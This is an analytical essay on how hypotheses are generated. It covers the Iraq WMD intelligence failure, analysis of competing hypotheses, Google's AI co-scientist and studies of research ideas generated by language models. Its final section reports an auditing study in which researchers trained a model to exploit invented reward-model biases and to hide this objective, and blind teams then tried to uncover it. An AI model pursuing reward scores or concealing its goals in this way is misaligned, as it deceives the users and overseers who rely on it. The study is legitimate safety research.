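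| Why did Iraq want aluminum tubes? | For centrifuges to enrich uranium | For artillery rockets | For rockets |
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? | Yes | The evidence is inadequate | No |
| Did Iraq have chemical and biological weapons? | Yes | None | It had destroyed its stocks in 1991 |
| Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors? | To protect hidden weapons and its security services | None | Partly to hide its weakness from Iran |

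The agencies disagreed only about details. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for rockets but still believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. The Energy Department also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but agreed that the nuclear program had restarted.

According to the Survey Group, Saddam ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in July 1991, after United Nations inspections proved more thorough than he had expected. Only a few officials knew, and Iraq did not document the destruction. Saddam wanted an end to economic sanctions, which the UN had tied to disarmament, but he also wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous. Iraq therefore did not fully cooperate with inspectors even when it had nothing incriminating to hide. Late in 2002 he told his senior officers that Iraq had no weapons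 of mass destruction. They were surprised, and many apparently still believed that he had kept some in reserve.

American analysts already had most of the pieces of this explanation. They thought that sanctions threatened Saddam's hold on power, that he wanted to intimidate his neighbors, and that his conventional forces were weak. The first point could have led them to suspect that he had destroyed his stocks, and the other two that he was bluffing. But the commission found that in twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, and they hadn't considered a bluff either.

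### Whether the missing hypothesis would have won

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) argues that the accepted view was much more plausible than the true one on the evidence available in 2002. Saddam had used chemical weapons successfully and had hidden his weapons programs before. He had money and skilled technicians, and no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors. A bluff seemed self-defeating, because it invited an American invasion to deter Iran, which was not about to attack. Jervis points out that opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world did not propose anything close to the true explanation either. He thinks that if somebody had written it down before the war, readers would have praised the author's imagination but remained unconvinced.

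Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it. The commission is harsher, saying that the agencies could have come much closer to the truth, but it also doubts that they would have accepted the neglected hypothesis if they had considered it.

A made-up calculation shows why it could still have mattered to consider the hypothesis that Iraq had no weapons. Suppose analysts had given it a 5 percent probability, and 95 percent to the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding some. Suppose also that a search has an even chance of missing well-hidden weapons. If there are no weapons, it is certain to find nothing. One failed search then raises the probability that Iraq has no weapons from 5 to 9.5 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 17 percent. Real searches are not fully independent, since the same method of concealment may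 defeat them all. But even a one in six chance that the weapons do not exist is worth reporting to a president who is considering a war over them.

Because analysts did not consider the alternative, they did not count failed searches against the accepted view. Jervis quotes a CIA memo that took "years of fruitless searches" as a sign that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons facilities well. The omission also affected what evidence the agencies collected. The CIA told its officers worldwide to look for information about Iraq's weapons programs but seldom asked them to report when people who should have known about such programs had seen no sign of them.

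### Techniques for widening the list

American intelligence agencies teach their analysts procedures called structured analytic techniques. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* says analysts need them because information is incomplete and the human mind has inherent limits. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) is a companion guide for the agency's introductory courses. Analysts can use several of these techniques to add hypotheses to a list.

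In structured brainstorming, members of a group write down ideas in silence, then sort them together and look for what is missing. The silence helps because people would otherwise have to take turns talking. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that, mainly for this reason, people who brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they take for granted and what would make each assumption false. Analysts had already taken the first step for Iraq in a December 1993 estimate, which stated the assumption that Saddam would not fully comply with UN resolutions. Writing an assumption down is not enough, though, since the agencies went on making this one for nine more years.

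In multiple hypothesis generation, analysts break the leading hypothesis into parts, such as what happened and why. They list alternatives for each part, combine them, and discard the combinations that make no sense. For example, three possible fates for Iraq's weapons stocks (kept, destroyed or decayed) and three possible reasons for obstructing inspectors (hiding weapons, deterring Iran or protecting Saddam from assassination) give nine combinations. Analysts would discard those in which Iraq hides weapons that no longer exist.

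In the simpler quadrant method, analysts choose the two factors they think matter most, take the extremes of each, and write a hypothesis for each of the four combinations. For Iraq, the factors could be whether it had banned weapons and what it wanted others to believe.

| | Wants others to believe it has none | Wants others to suspect it has some |
|---|---|---|
| Has weapons | Hides them | Hints at them to deter an attack |
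| Has no weapons | Cooperates and proves it | Keeps the matter unclear |

The accepted view is at the top left and the neglected one at the bottom right. Anyone who drew this table in 2002 would have had to write something in the bottom-right box, however unlikely it seemed. But these factors are easy to choose now that we know the answer. An analyst in 2002 might have chosen the size of the chemical stockpile and the progress of the nuclear program, which would have produced four versions of the accepted view. The table is also too simple, because Saddam wanted the UN to believe one thing and Iran another. Treating them as separate audiences would give eight combinations.

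The agencies can also ask somebody else to challenge the list. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, and a red team tries to think as the adversary would. Jervis says nobody did either on Iraq. The official responsible for intelligence on the region told the commission that the idea that Saddam had destroyed his weapons was so far from analysts' understanding of Iraq that it would have been very difficult to publish "even as a 'red-team' exercise". Outsiders might not have helped much, since most shared the same assumptions. Regional specialists inside the agencies might have done better, but weapons specialists supervised most of the work.

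### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known structured technique comes from Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), is a response to analysts who pick the likeliest answer, find evidence that fits it and stop. Heuer's method, usually called ACH, has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who have different perspectives.
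2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and any evidence that is missing but should be there.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between them.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is, mainly by trying to disprove it.
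6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Only the first step is a procedure for producing hypotheses. In step 4, analysts consider whether to add any, and the questions in step 2 may make somebody think of one, but neither step includes a way to find them. Heuer says that people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". He recommends brainstorming in a mixed group and not judging the ideas until the group has listed them all.

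A small version of Heuer's table shows how much depends on that first step.

| Evidence | Iraq is hiding weapons | Iraq has disarmed and wants to prove it | Iraq has disarmed and wants Iran to be unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used chemical weapons in the 1980s | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It obstructs inspectors | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| It buys goods through front companies | Fits | Fits | Fits |
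| Inspectors find no stocks after 1996 | Fits, if they are well hidden | Fits | Fits |

With only the first two hypotheses, the obstruction is the only item that distinguishes between them, and it favors hidden weapons. But it fits the third hypothesis as well as it fits hidden weapons. An incomplete list of hypotheses can therefore make evidence look much more informative than it is. The front companies don't separate hidden weapons from the third hypothesis either, because Iraq also used them to buy legitimate goods. The full table leaves these two tied, so an analyst would have to judge which is more plausible, and Jervis thinks most would have chosen hidden weapons.

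Step 2 could have prompted analysts to look for better evidence. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, a summary of an event on the commission's findings, says that analysts failed to ask what Iraq would look like if Saddam had no weapons programs. But an analyst would ask this only if that hypothesis were already on the list.

Heuer also warned against dropping a hypothesis just because no evidence supports it. His example was deception by an opponent, which leaves few traces if done well. By 2002 American analysts had, if anything, taken this lesson too far. They suspected Iraq of concealing weapons and took the lack of evidence as confirmation, but did not suspect it of pretending to have them.

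### Tests of the method

Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They gave 24 people evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, along with three possible causes. ACH reduced the bias, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. Because the participants were given the hypotheses, the experiment measured how they evaluated hypotheses but not how they generated them.

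Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use ACH or not. The analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given statistics about each tribe. This experiment too tested only how analysts evaluate hypotheses. Those told to use ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They were also less likely to consider how common each tribe was. This is worrying because this kind of background probability made the accepted view of Iraq so plausible, and ACH leaves it out unless the analyst thinks to list it as evidence.

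Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already reported other results from the same experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent (they broke basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent) and marginally less accurate. Because both papers report on the same experiment, they should not count as two independent failures of the method.

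Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in 2019. It did not reduce confirmation bias or stop the order of the evidence from swaying people's judgments. Karvetski and Mandel then tested ACH with evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found that it did not make people's probabilities more coherent. Like both of these studies, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) measured how people judge evidence. It examined whether the way ACH arranges information helps to reduce confirmation bias.

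None of these experiments measured whether ACH's first step, generating hypotheses, helps people think of more or better ones. Supplying the hypotheses lets experimenters score everyone's answers against a known result, but it removes the difficulty that mattered most in Iraq, which was thinking of the hypotheses. The experiments do give some reason to doubt that ACH improves how people judge hypotheses.

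### How complete a list seems

Two older lines of research are more relevant to that step. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied fault trees, diagrams engineers use to list the ways something can fail. They asked people how often each branch of such a tree explains why a car won't start. Some people saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the main branches removed.

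| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5% | Removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

If people shown the pruned tree had noticed what was missing, they would have given "all other problems" 47 percent, the sum of the 8 percent from the full tree and the 39 percent that belonged to the missing branches. They gave it 14 percent. Professional mechanics did better, but gave it only 22 percent when they should have given it 44. Asking people to think about how complete the tree was helped only partly.

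Edward Hirt and John Castellan objected in 1988 that some people may have assigned the missing causes to similar branches rather than forgetting them. For instance, someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter as a battery problem. This probably explains part of the result, but it should reassure an analyst less than a mechanic, because a hypothesis filed under the wrong heading won't lead to the right test.

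Fischhoff and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, but Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma asked people to produce their own. In one task, participants read which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. They left out many likely majors, yet rated their lists as far more complete than they were. Thomas Mehle found the same overconfidence in 1982 when he asked mechanics and novices to suggest causes for car faults.

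These experiments used everyday problems for which the researchers knew the main possibilities. Philosophers who worry about unconceived alternatives lack that knowledge, as did the analysts of 2002. But if people overestimate how complete their lists are when the missing items are as familiar as a car's ignition, they are unlikely to do better with the motives of a secretive dictator. Analysts will probably underestimate the chance that the truth is not on their list.

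### What visible reasoning is worth

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that the techniques serve purposes besides accuracy. Heuer recommends ACH partly because it leaves an "audit trail" showing what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. He adds that analysts who fill in the table often discover that their conclusion depends on very few of the items in it.

This reply has some force in the case of Iraq. Jervis's main criticism is that the analysts didn't realize how much they were relying on plausibility, and so didn't tell their readers. With a table like the one above, a policymaker could have seen that most of the evidence fit more than one explanation. The estimate would have been better with a clearer account of its grounds, even if its conclusion had stayed the same.

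But the audit trail is useful only if it records how the analysts reasoned, and Dhami and colleagues found that analysts told to use ACH skipped some of its steps. A table filled in afterward to justify a judgment could make weak reasoning look rigorous. A more serious problem is that the audit trail shows only the hypotheses the analysts considered, so readers have to notice for themselves which ones are missing. In the fault-tree experiment, even mechanics were bad at noticing what was missing from a list of reasons why a car won't start.

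A reviewer would probably do better to write a separate list of hypotheses before seeing the analysts' table. Comparing the two lists then gives a rough idea of how many hypotheses both missed, by a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If one list has eight hypotheses, the other has six, and four appear on both, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The lists contain ten between them, so about two are missing. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the analysts think independently. In 2002 most people's lists would have matched closely because they shared assumptions about Saddam, and the calculation would have wrongly suggested that almost nothing was missing.

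## Google's AI co-scientist: hypotheses from language models

Writing a second list of hypotheses takes little effort if a program can do it. Large language models can suggest explanations in almost any field, whereas Adam could only pair genes with enzymes. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research up to February 2026, divides abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. It finds that researchers use the word "abduction" for tests of either stage, so a good score may show only that a model chose well from a list it was given. The survey also warns that a model can pick the right answer without reasoning to an explanation. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, attempts both stages.

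### From a research goal to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several "agents", each of which is Google's Gemini 2.0 model with its own written instructions. A scientist writes a research goal and optionally adds background papers and constraints. A supervising agent then divides the work into tasks for the agents.

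The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers, summarizes them and proposes hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts, and looks for chains of assumptions that would amount to a discovery if each were true. The reflection agent reviews each proposal. It discards obviously flawed ones without looking anything up, checks the rest against the literature, and splits them into separate assumptions to test one at a time. It also checks whether a hypothesis would explain published results better than existing explanations do. This step is the closest to Peirce's schema, but Gottweis and colleagues say it often finds nothing important.

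The ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. It keeps score with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and A's rating then changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess. A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76 percent of the time, so it gains only 8 points if it wins but loses 24 if it doesn't.

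The evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones by combining or simplifying them, drawing analogies, or deliberately moving away from them. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea. Another agent groups similar hypotheses, and a last one summarizes recurring criticisms. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, but the underlying model does not change.

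Only the generation and evolution agents add hypotheses. Reviews and matches can improve the order of the list and steer the next round of generation, but if neither agent proposes the true hypothesis, the tournament will still rank another one first. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. These ratings came from Gemini's comparisons, so they are not independent evidence that the later hypotheses were better.

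Other results suggest the selection is fairly weak. Gottweis and colleagues tested the reflection agent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the agent would rate the correct one higher about 65 percent of the time, with or without web search. In a blind comparison on 11 research goals, experts ranked the co-scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

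### Drugs for leukemia

Laboratory tests are better evidence than ratings. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system to find new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. One of these, binimetinib, was effective at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But doctors had already tried it on patients with one form of the disease, with limited success, so the system had at most found a new way to use it.

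The researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 that produced half the maximum effect in each type of cell.

| Cells | KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukemia | 180 |
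| HL-60, leukemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues stress that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the TK6 cells they used for comparison. But the TK6 cells were more sensitive than two of the four types of leukemia cells, and almost ten times as sensitive as one of them, MOLM-13. They suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukemia cells. That would explain the pattern, but they need new data to test the hypothesis because they drew it from these results.

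The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a stronger combined effect than expected on MOLM-13 cells, three on KG-1a cells, and two on both. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts picked three of the targets it proposed, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue.

These are respectable results for a few hours of an expert's time, but the system's contribution is unclear. Experts chose which candidates to test, and the leukemia experiments didn't compare those candidates with drugs that oncologists picked without the system or with drugs drawn at random from plausible cancer drugs. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that many such drugs kill cancer cells in a dish but later fail in patients.

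### Borrowed tails

The system's best-known hypothesis concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. These stretches build their own heads but need tails from phages. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria, when a phage's tail usually fits only a few.

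He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report the laboratory's answer, which is that cf-PICIs take tails from phages of unrelated species. A head with a different tail can inject its DNA into a different host. The team had worked this out before it tried Google's system but had not published it because a patent was pending (Horizons, *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, 2025). The team chose a question it had already answered because checking a new answer could have taken years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

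The system received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their range of hosts. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his research, and Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Google said no. The headline's comparison is uneven, since the laboratory spent much of its ten years on experiments and the system did none. Penadés told the BBC that the system's other four hypotheses made sense, and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of.

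The main objection is that the team had published much of the answer in a 2023 paper that was among the material it gave the system. That paper showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, but the team then thought the phages had to be infecting the same cell. It later found that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

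The missing step was therefore to drop a restriction. This can be a real discovery, as when Kepler gave up the assumption that orbits are circles. But Kepler did so because circles didn't fit the observations, whereas the system may simply not have taken into account the restriction that had held the biologists back. The people who prepared the material that guided its reading also knew the answer already, so they may have mentioned the facts that pointed toward it, even without intending to.

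It was also a single question, and Penadés and Costa co-wrote the paper that presents the system. Like Peirce's story of the watch, it is a striking success that doesn't show how often similar attempts fail. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she isn't surprised an AI can combine existing information into new knowledge, but called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

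### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them different

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto made a broader comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each, and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate proposals on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers then rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the model had written each one.

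| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.84 | 4.68 |
| Model, ranked by a model | 5.64 | 4.85 |
| Model, ranked by one of the researchers | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored significantly higher than the people's for novelty and slightly lower for feasibility. But the people may not have offered their best work. 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

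The automatic ranking was again the weaker part. It used a tournament of paired comparisons, much like the co-scientist's, and matched the human reviewers' judgments of which ideas were good 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56 percent of the time, so part of the problem is that untested ideas are hard to judge reliably.

Si and colleagues also found that the model repeated itself. They had it generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic and counted two as duplicates if software rated their meanings as similar enough. Only about 200 were distinct, and new ones became rarer as the total grew. Asking for more ideas may therefore not help. If a model draws at random from 200 equally likely ideas, each will come up about 20 times in 4,000 draws, and the chance that any particular one never appears is about one in 500 million.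 Real ideas aren't equally likely, so a few rare ones would still turn up, but slowly. The co-scientist can detect repetition by grouping similar hypotheses, and it instructs its evolution agent to depart from earlier ones, but neither measure guarantees an idea outside the model's usual range.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out, without saying whether it came from a person or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. After the projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

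The second study is more informative because its reviewers could see the results of finished projects instead of guessing whether a proposal would work. It also casts doubt on the co-scientist's expert ratings, which were based on proposals. But these experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. The co-scientist's design works with any language model, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it was making the system available to individual researchers, so the figures may not describe what its users get now.

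### Whether abduction needs a body

Some critics think language models cannot perform abduction however good they become. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues this using the example of Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. Zahavy grants that a current model could plausibly derive Einstein's equations from his assumptions, but denies that it could have jumped to those assumptions.

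Zahavy's first premise is that Einstein had almost no data that required a new theory. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the axioms of his new theory either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein found them by imagining what a person would feel in a closed box accelerating through empty space. The person would see dropped objects fall exactly as on Earth, which suggested to Einstein that acceleration and gravity are equivalent.

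Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction. The term is Magnani's, for hypotheses that come from handling things, but Zahavy applies it to a situation Einstein only imagined. Zahavy thinks language models can't do it because they manipulate words without any experience of what the words refer to. As a remedy, he proposes simulated worlds in which a program can intervene and see what happens.

One weakness in this argument is that Einstein did have a surprising fact to explain. Experiments had shown to within one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Zahavy quotes Einstein saying that this "uncommonly peculiar" law gained a deep meaning as soon as he had the idea. In Peirce's terms, the law would be a matter of course if acceleration and gravity were equivalent. The law had been published, so a system that only reads could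 have started from it too. Even if Einstein needed his bodily sense of falling to find the answer, his case would not show that this is the only way to find it.

In *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026), Farmer replies to Zahavy and disputes the claim that every scientific abduction requires an agent with a body in continuous contact with the world. Farmer accepts that bodies help, and that people with bodies created the diagrams and notation that models learn from. But he argues that an inference needs only a representation that makes the relevant structure visible. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) similarly argues that a body is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, as long as something ties symbols to consistent meanings.

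Farmer's evidence is a July 2026 session with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He showed it a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind, and told it to search the web for similar-looking images and study their sources. The model found that the figure, like maps of how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies, covered a sphere with short lines whose two ends look the same. It then proposed that the two fields use equivalent mathematics.

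The proposal can be checked. Any pattern on a sphere is a sum of components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, from coarse to fine. Farmer reports that, apart from a constant factor, the central operation in both fields multiplies each component by

(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2).

This is zero when ℓ is 0 or 1 and 24 when ℓ is 2, so both operations remove the two coarsest components. A superficial likeness between two pictures would not normally lead to such an exact match.

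Farmer admits that the episode was uncontrolled. He supplied the search strategy, the figure contained equations as well as lines, and he had worked with the same model on the same research before. He did the checks in the same project, and nobody has repeated them independently. He proposes a test with 30 scientific figures, including decoys that look alike but have different mathematics. He has not yet run it.

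The two sides are partly discussing different things. Farmer's example links two existing pieces of mathematics, while Zahavy is concerned with axioms that have no symbols yet. Farmer says his method isn't meant to produce hypotheses about causes or mechanisms. The co-scientist's hypothesis about phage tails is therefore a more direct challenge to Zahavy, since it proposes a mechanism that would make a puzzling fact a matter of course. Zahavy could answer that the hypothesis only recombines known concepts, which is his criticism of other automated research systems. But then the dispute is about how new a concept has to be, and having a body no longer matters in itself. By that standard, Young's idea that light waves can cancel each other, as sound waves do, might not count as abduction either. Peirce did trace the guessing instinct to the bodily needs of animals, but his schema puts no condition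 on who or what does the guessing.

### New to whom?

A generated hypothesis can be "novel" in three senses. It is new to the model if it was not in the training text, the prompt or anything the model looked up. It is new to the field if no researcher had thought of it, and new to the literature if nobody had published it.

A hypothesis can be new in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company announces that its model has discovered an enzyme, and a research group replies that it had studied the same enzyme for years and had typed its unpublished findings into conversations with the model. If the group is right, the discovery was new to the published record but not to the field. It was new to the model only if those findings were in neither its training text nor the session that produced the result. The table shows in which senses three real hypotheses were new.

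| Hypothesis | New to the model? | New to the field? | New to the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs take tails from other species' phages | Its parts were not | No, the Imperial team knew | Yes, though much of it was published |
| KIRA6 works against leukemia | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently, though others had tried the same target |
| Gravitational-wave memory and galaxy maps share their mathematics | Unknown | Unknown | Farmer found no earlier statement of it |

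The first column is the hardest to fill in. Outsiders usually can't search a model's training text, and the model keeps no record of which documents its ideas came from. It may paraphrase a sentence from an obscure paper or infer the same idea from several better-known papers, and the output can look identical. Researchers also can't rely on the model to recognize an old idea. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reflection agent already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Even with search, the co-scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It can also miss a paper that describes the same idea in another field's vocabulary.

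Researchers can rule out that a model recalled a finished answer by asking it a question whose answer appeared only after its training ended and turning off its access to later publications. The Imperial team's unpublished result served the same purpose. But neither method shows how much of the answer was in the papers the system could read. To measure that, the team could have given the same introduction and references to microbiologists who didn't know the result, and counted how many thought of the tails.

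## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

To test how well people can find a language model's goals, researchers can run an auditing game, in which one group trains an objective or a behavior into a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score everyone's hypotheses immediately, whereas the intelligence analysts of 2002 couldn't check theirs until after an invasion. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

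### Fifty-two invented biases

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that scores each answer by imitating human judgments. Training favors the kinds of answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to pursue high scores even when people would not want the result. Marks and colleagues set out to build a chatbot with this objective.

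The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and a dislike of answers that advise seeing a doctor. They had a language model write news articles, research abstracts and company memos that presented these biases as real, many of them citing an imaginary Oxford study. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving out five, and not to admit what it was doing.

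Training does not directly set a model's goal, so Marks and colleagues had to hypothesize what goal their own model had. They say that a model has an objective if it consistently behaves as if pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones absent from training. The table shows how the predictions of three hypotheses differ in settings absent from training.

| Goal hypothesis | Exploits the five biases left out of training? | Acts on a new reward-model bias it reads about in a news article? | Acts as readily on a bias of, say, mathematicians? |
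|---|---|---|---|
| It has 47 separate habits | No | No | No |
| It goes along with any preference it reads about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does whatever it believes reward models rate highly | Yes | Yes | No |

The results matched the last row. The model exploited the five remaining biases more often as training went on, and it acted on new biases more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to anyone else. Models not trained on the invented documents did this much less. The tests are good evidence against the first two hypotheses, but they do not rule out other objectives, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that they do.

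### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had acquired its habits. After open-ended exploration, each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. A team succeeded if it traced this habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identified more than 90 percent of the biases. The times below are how long teams took to discover that the model had this knowledge. Once a team had discovered this, the rest of the task was easy.

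| Team | Access | First clue to the right idea | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | An internal signal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | A list of odd habits, then an internal signal | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Words that recurred in the model's output | 6 | 10 |
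| 4 | Conversation only | None | Over 14 | Over 70, without success |

The first three teams had 4.5 million passages of training text, about 450 of which (0.01 percent) came from the invented documents. All three succeeded by finding some of those passages.

Team 1 was a single researcher who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns called features. People interpret a feature by reading the training passages in which it is most active. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase from the game's instructions. The researcher then looked through almost 200 features before one led to passages about reward-model biases.

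Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. They found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject like this, then looked at similar features. When they gave the model a list of the habits, they found the documents through its eighth most active feature.

Team 3 collected hundreds of samples of the model's output and noticed mentions of reward models and of an Oxford study. They planned to search the training data for those words, but a search for the names of two fictional people from a training example succeeded first. One of the names also appeared in an invented document, where it belonged to somebody else. The overlap was an accident of the game, because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same few names.

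Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, came close to finding the hidden objective. When they asked the model to rate itself for sycophancy, the tendency to tell others what they want to hear, its average score was 8.5 out of 10. But the team never worked out whom the model was trying to please, and found less than 15 percent of the behaviors. Marks and colleagues had the impression that "the space of hypotheses Team 4 needed to search over was very large". For example, Team 4 could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly. The other teams could see that the training conversations contained no examples of some of the habits.

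Some teams also followed false leads. Two spent time investigating why the model gave the year as 2025, which was only a side effect of the dates in the invented documents. The model also tended to mention the atomic numbers of elements and the populations of countries, and some teams searched these numbers for coded messages. The numbers were a real clue, but these teams misinterpreted them. The model inserted them because of another invented bias.

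### What the times can and cannot show

The teams' times are weak evidence about which method is best. Marks and colleagues had planned to give only one team sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, one member of that team, in New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, were awake. The organizers then made this person Team 1 and everyone who had not seen the solution Team 2. Team 1's 90 minutes is therefore the time of the fastest member of a larger group, and Team 2 needed 31 researcher-hours with the same tools.

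Marks and colleagues also found that Team 1 may not have needed the internal signal. They ran the sentence Team 1 had used through an ordinary search program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came up twentieth. The search program used no information from the model, so Team 1's success does not show that the tool revealed something hidden in the model.

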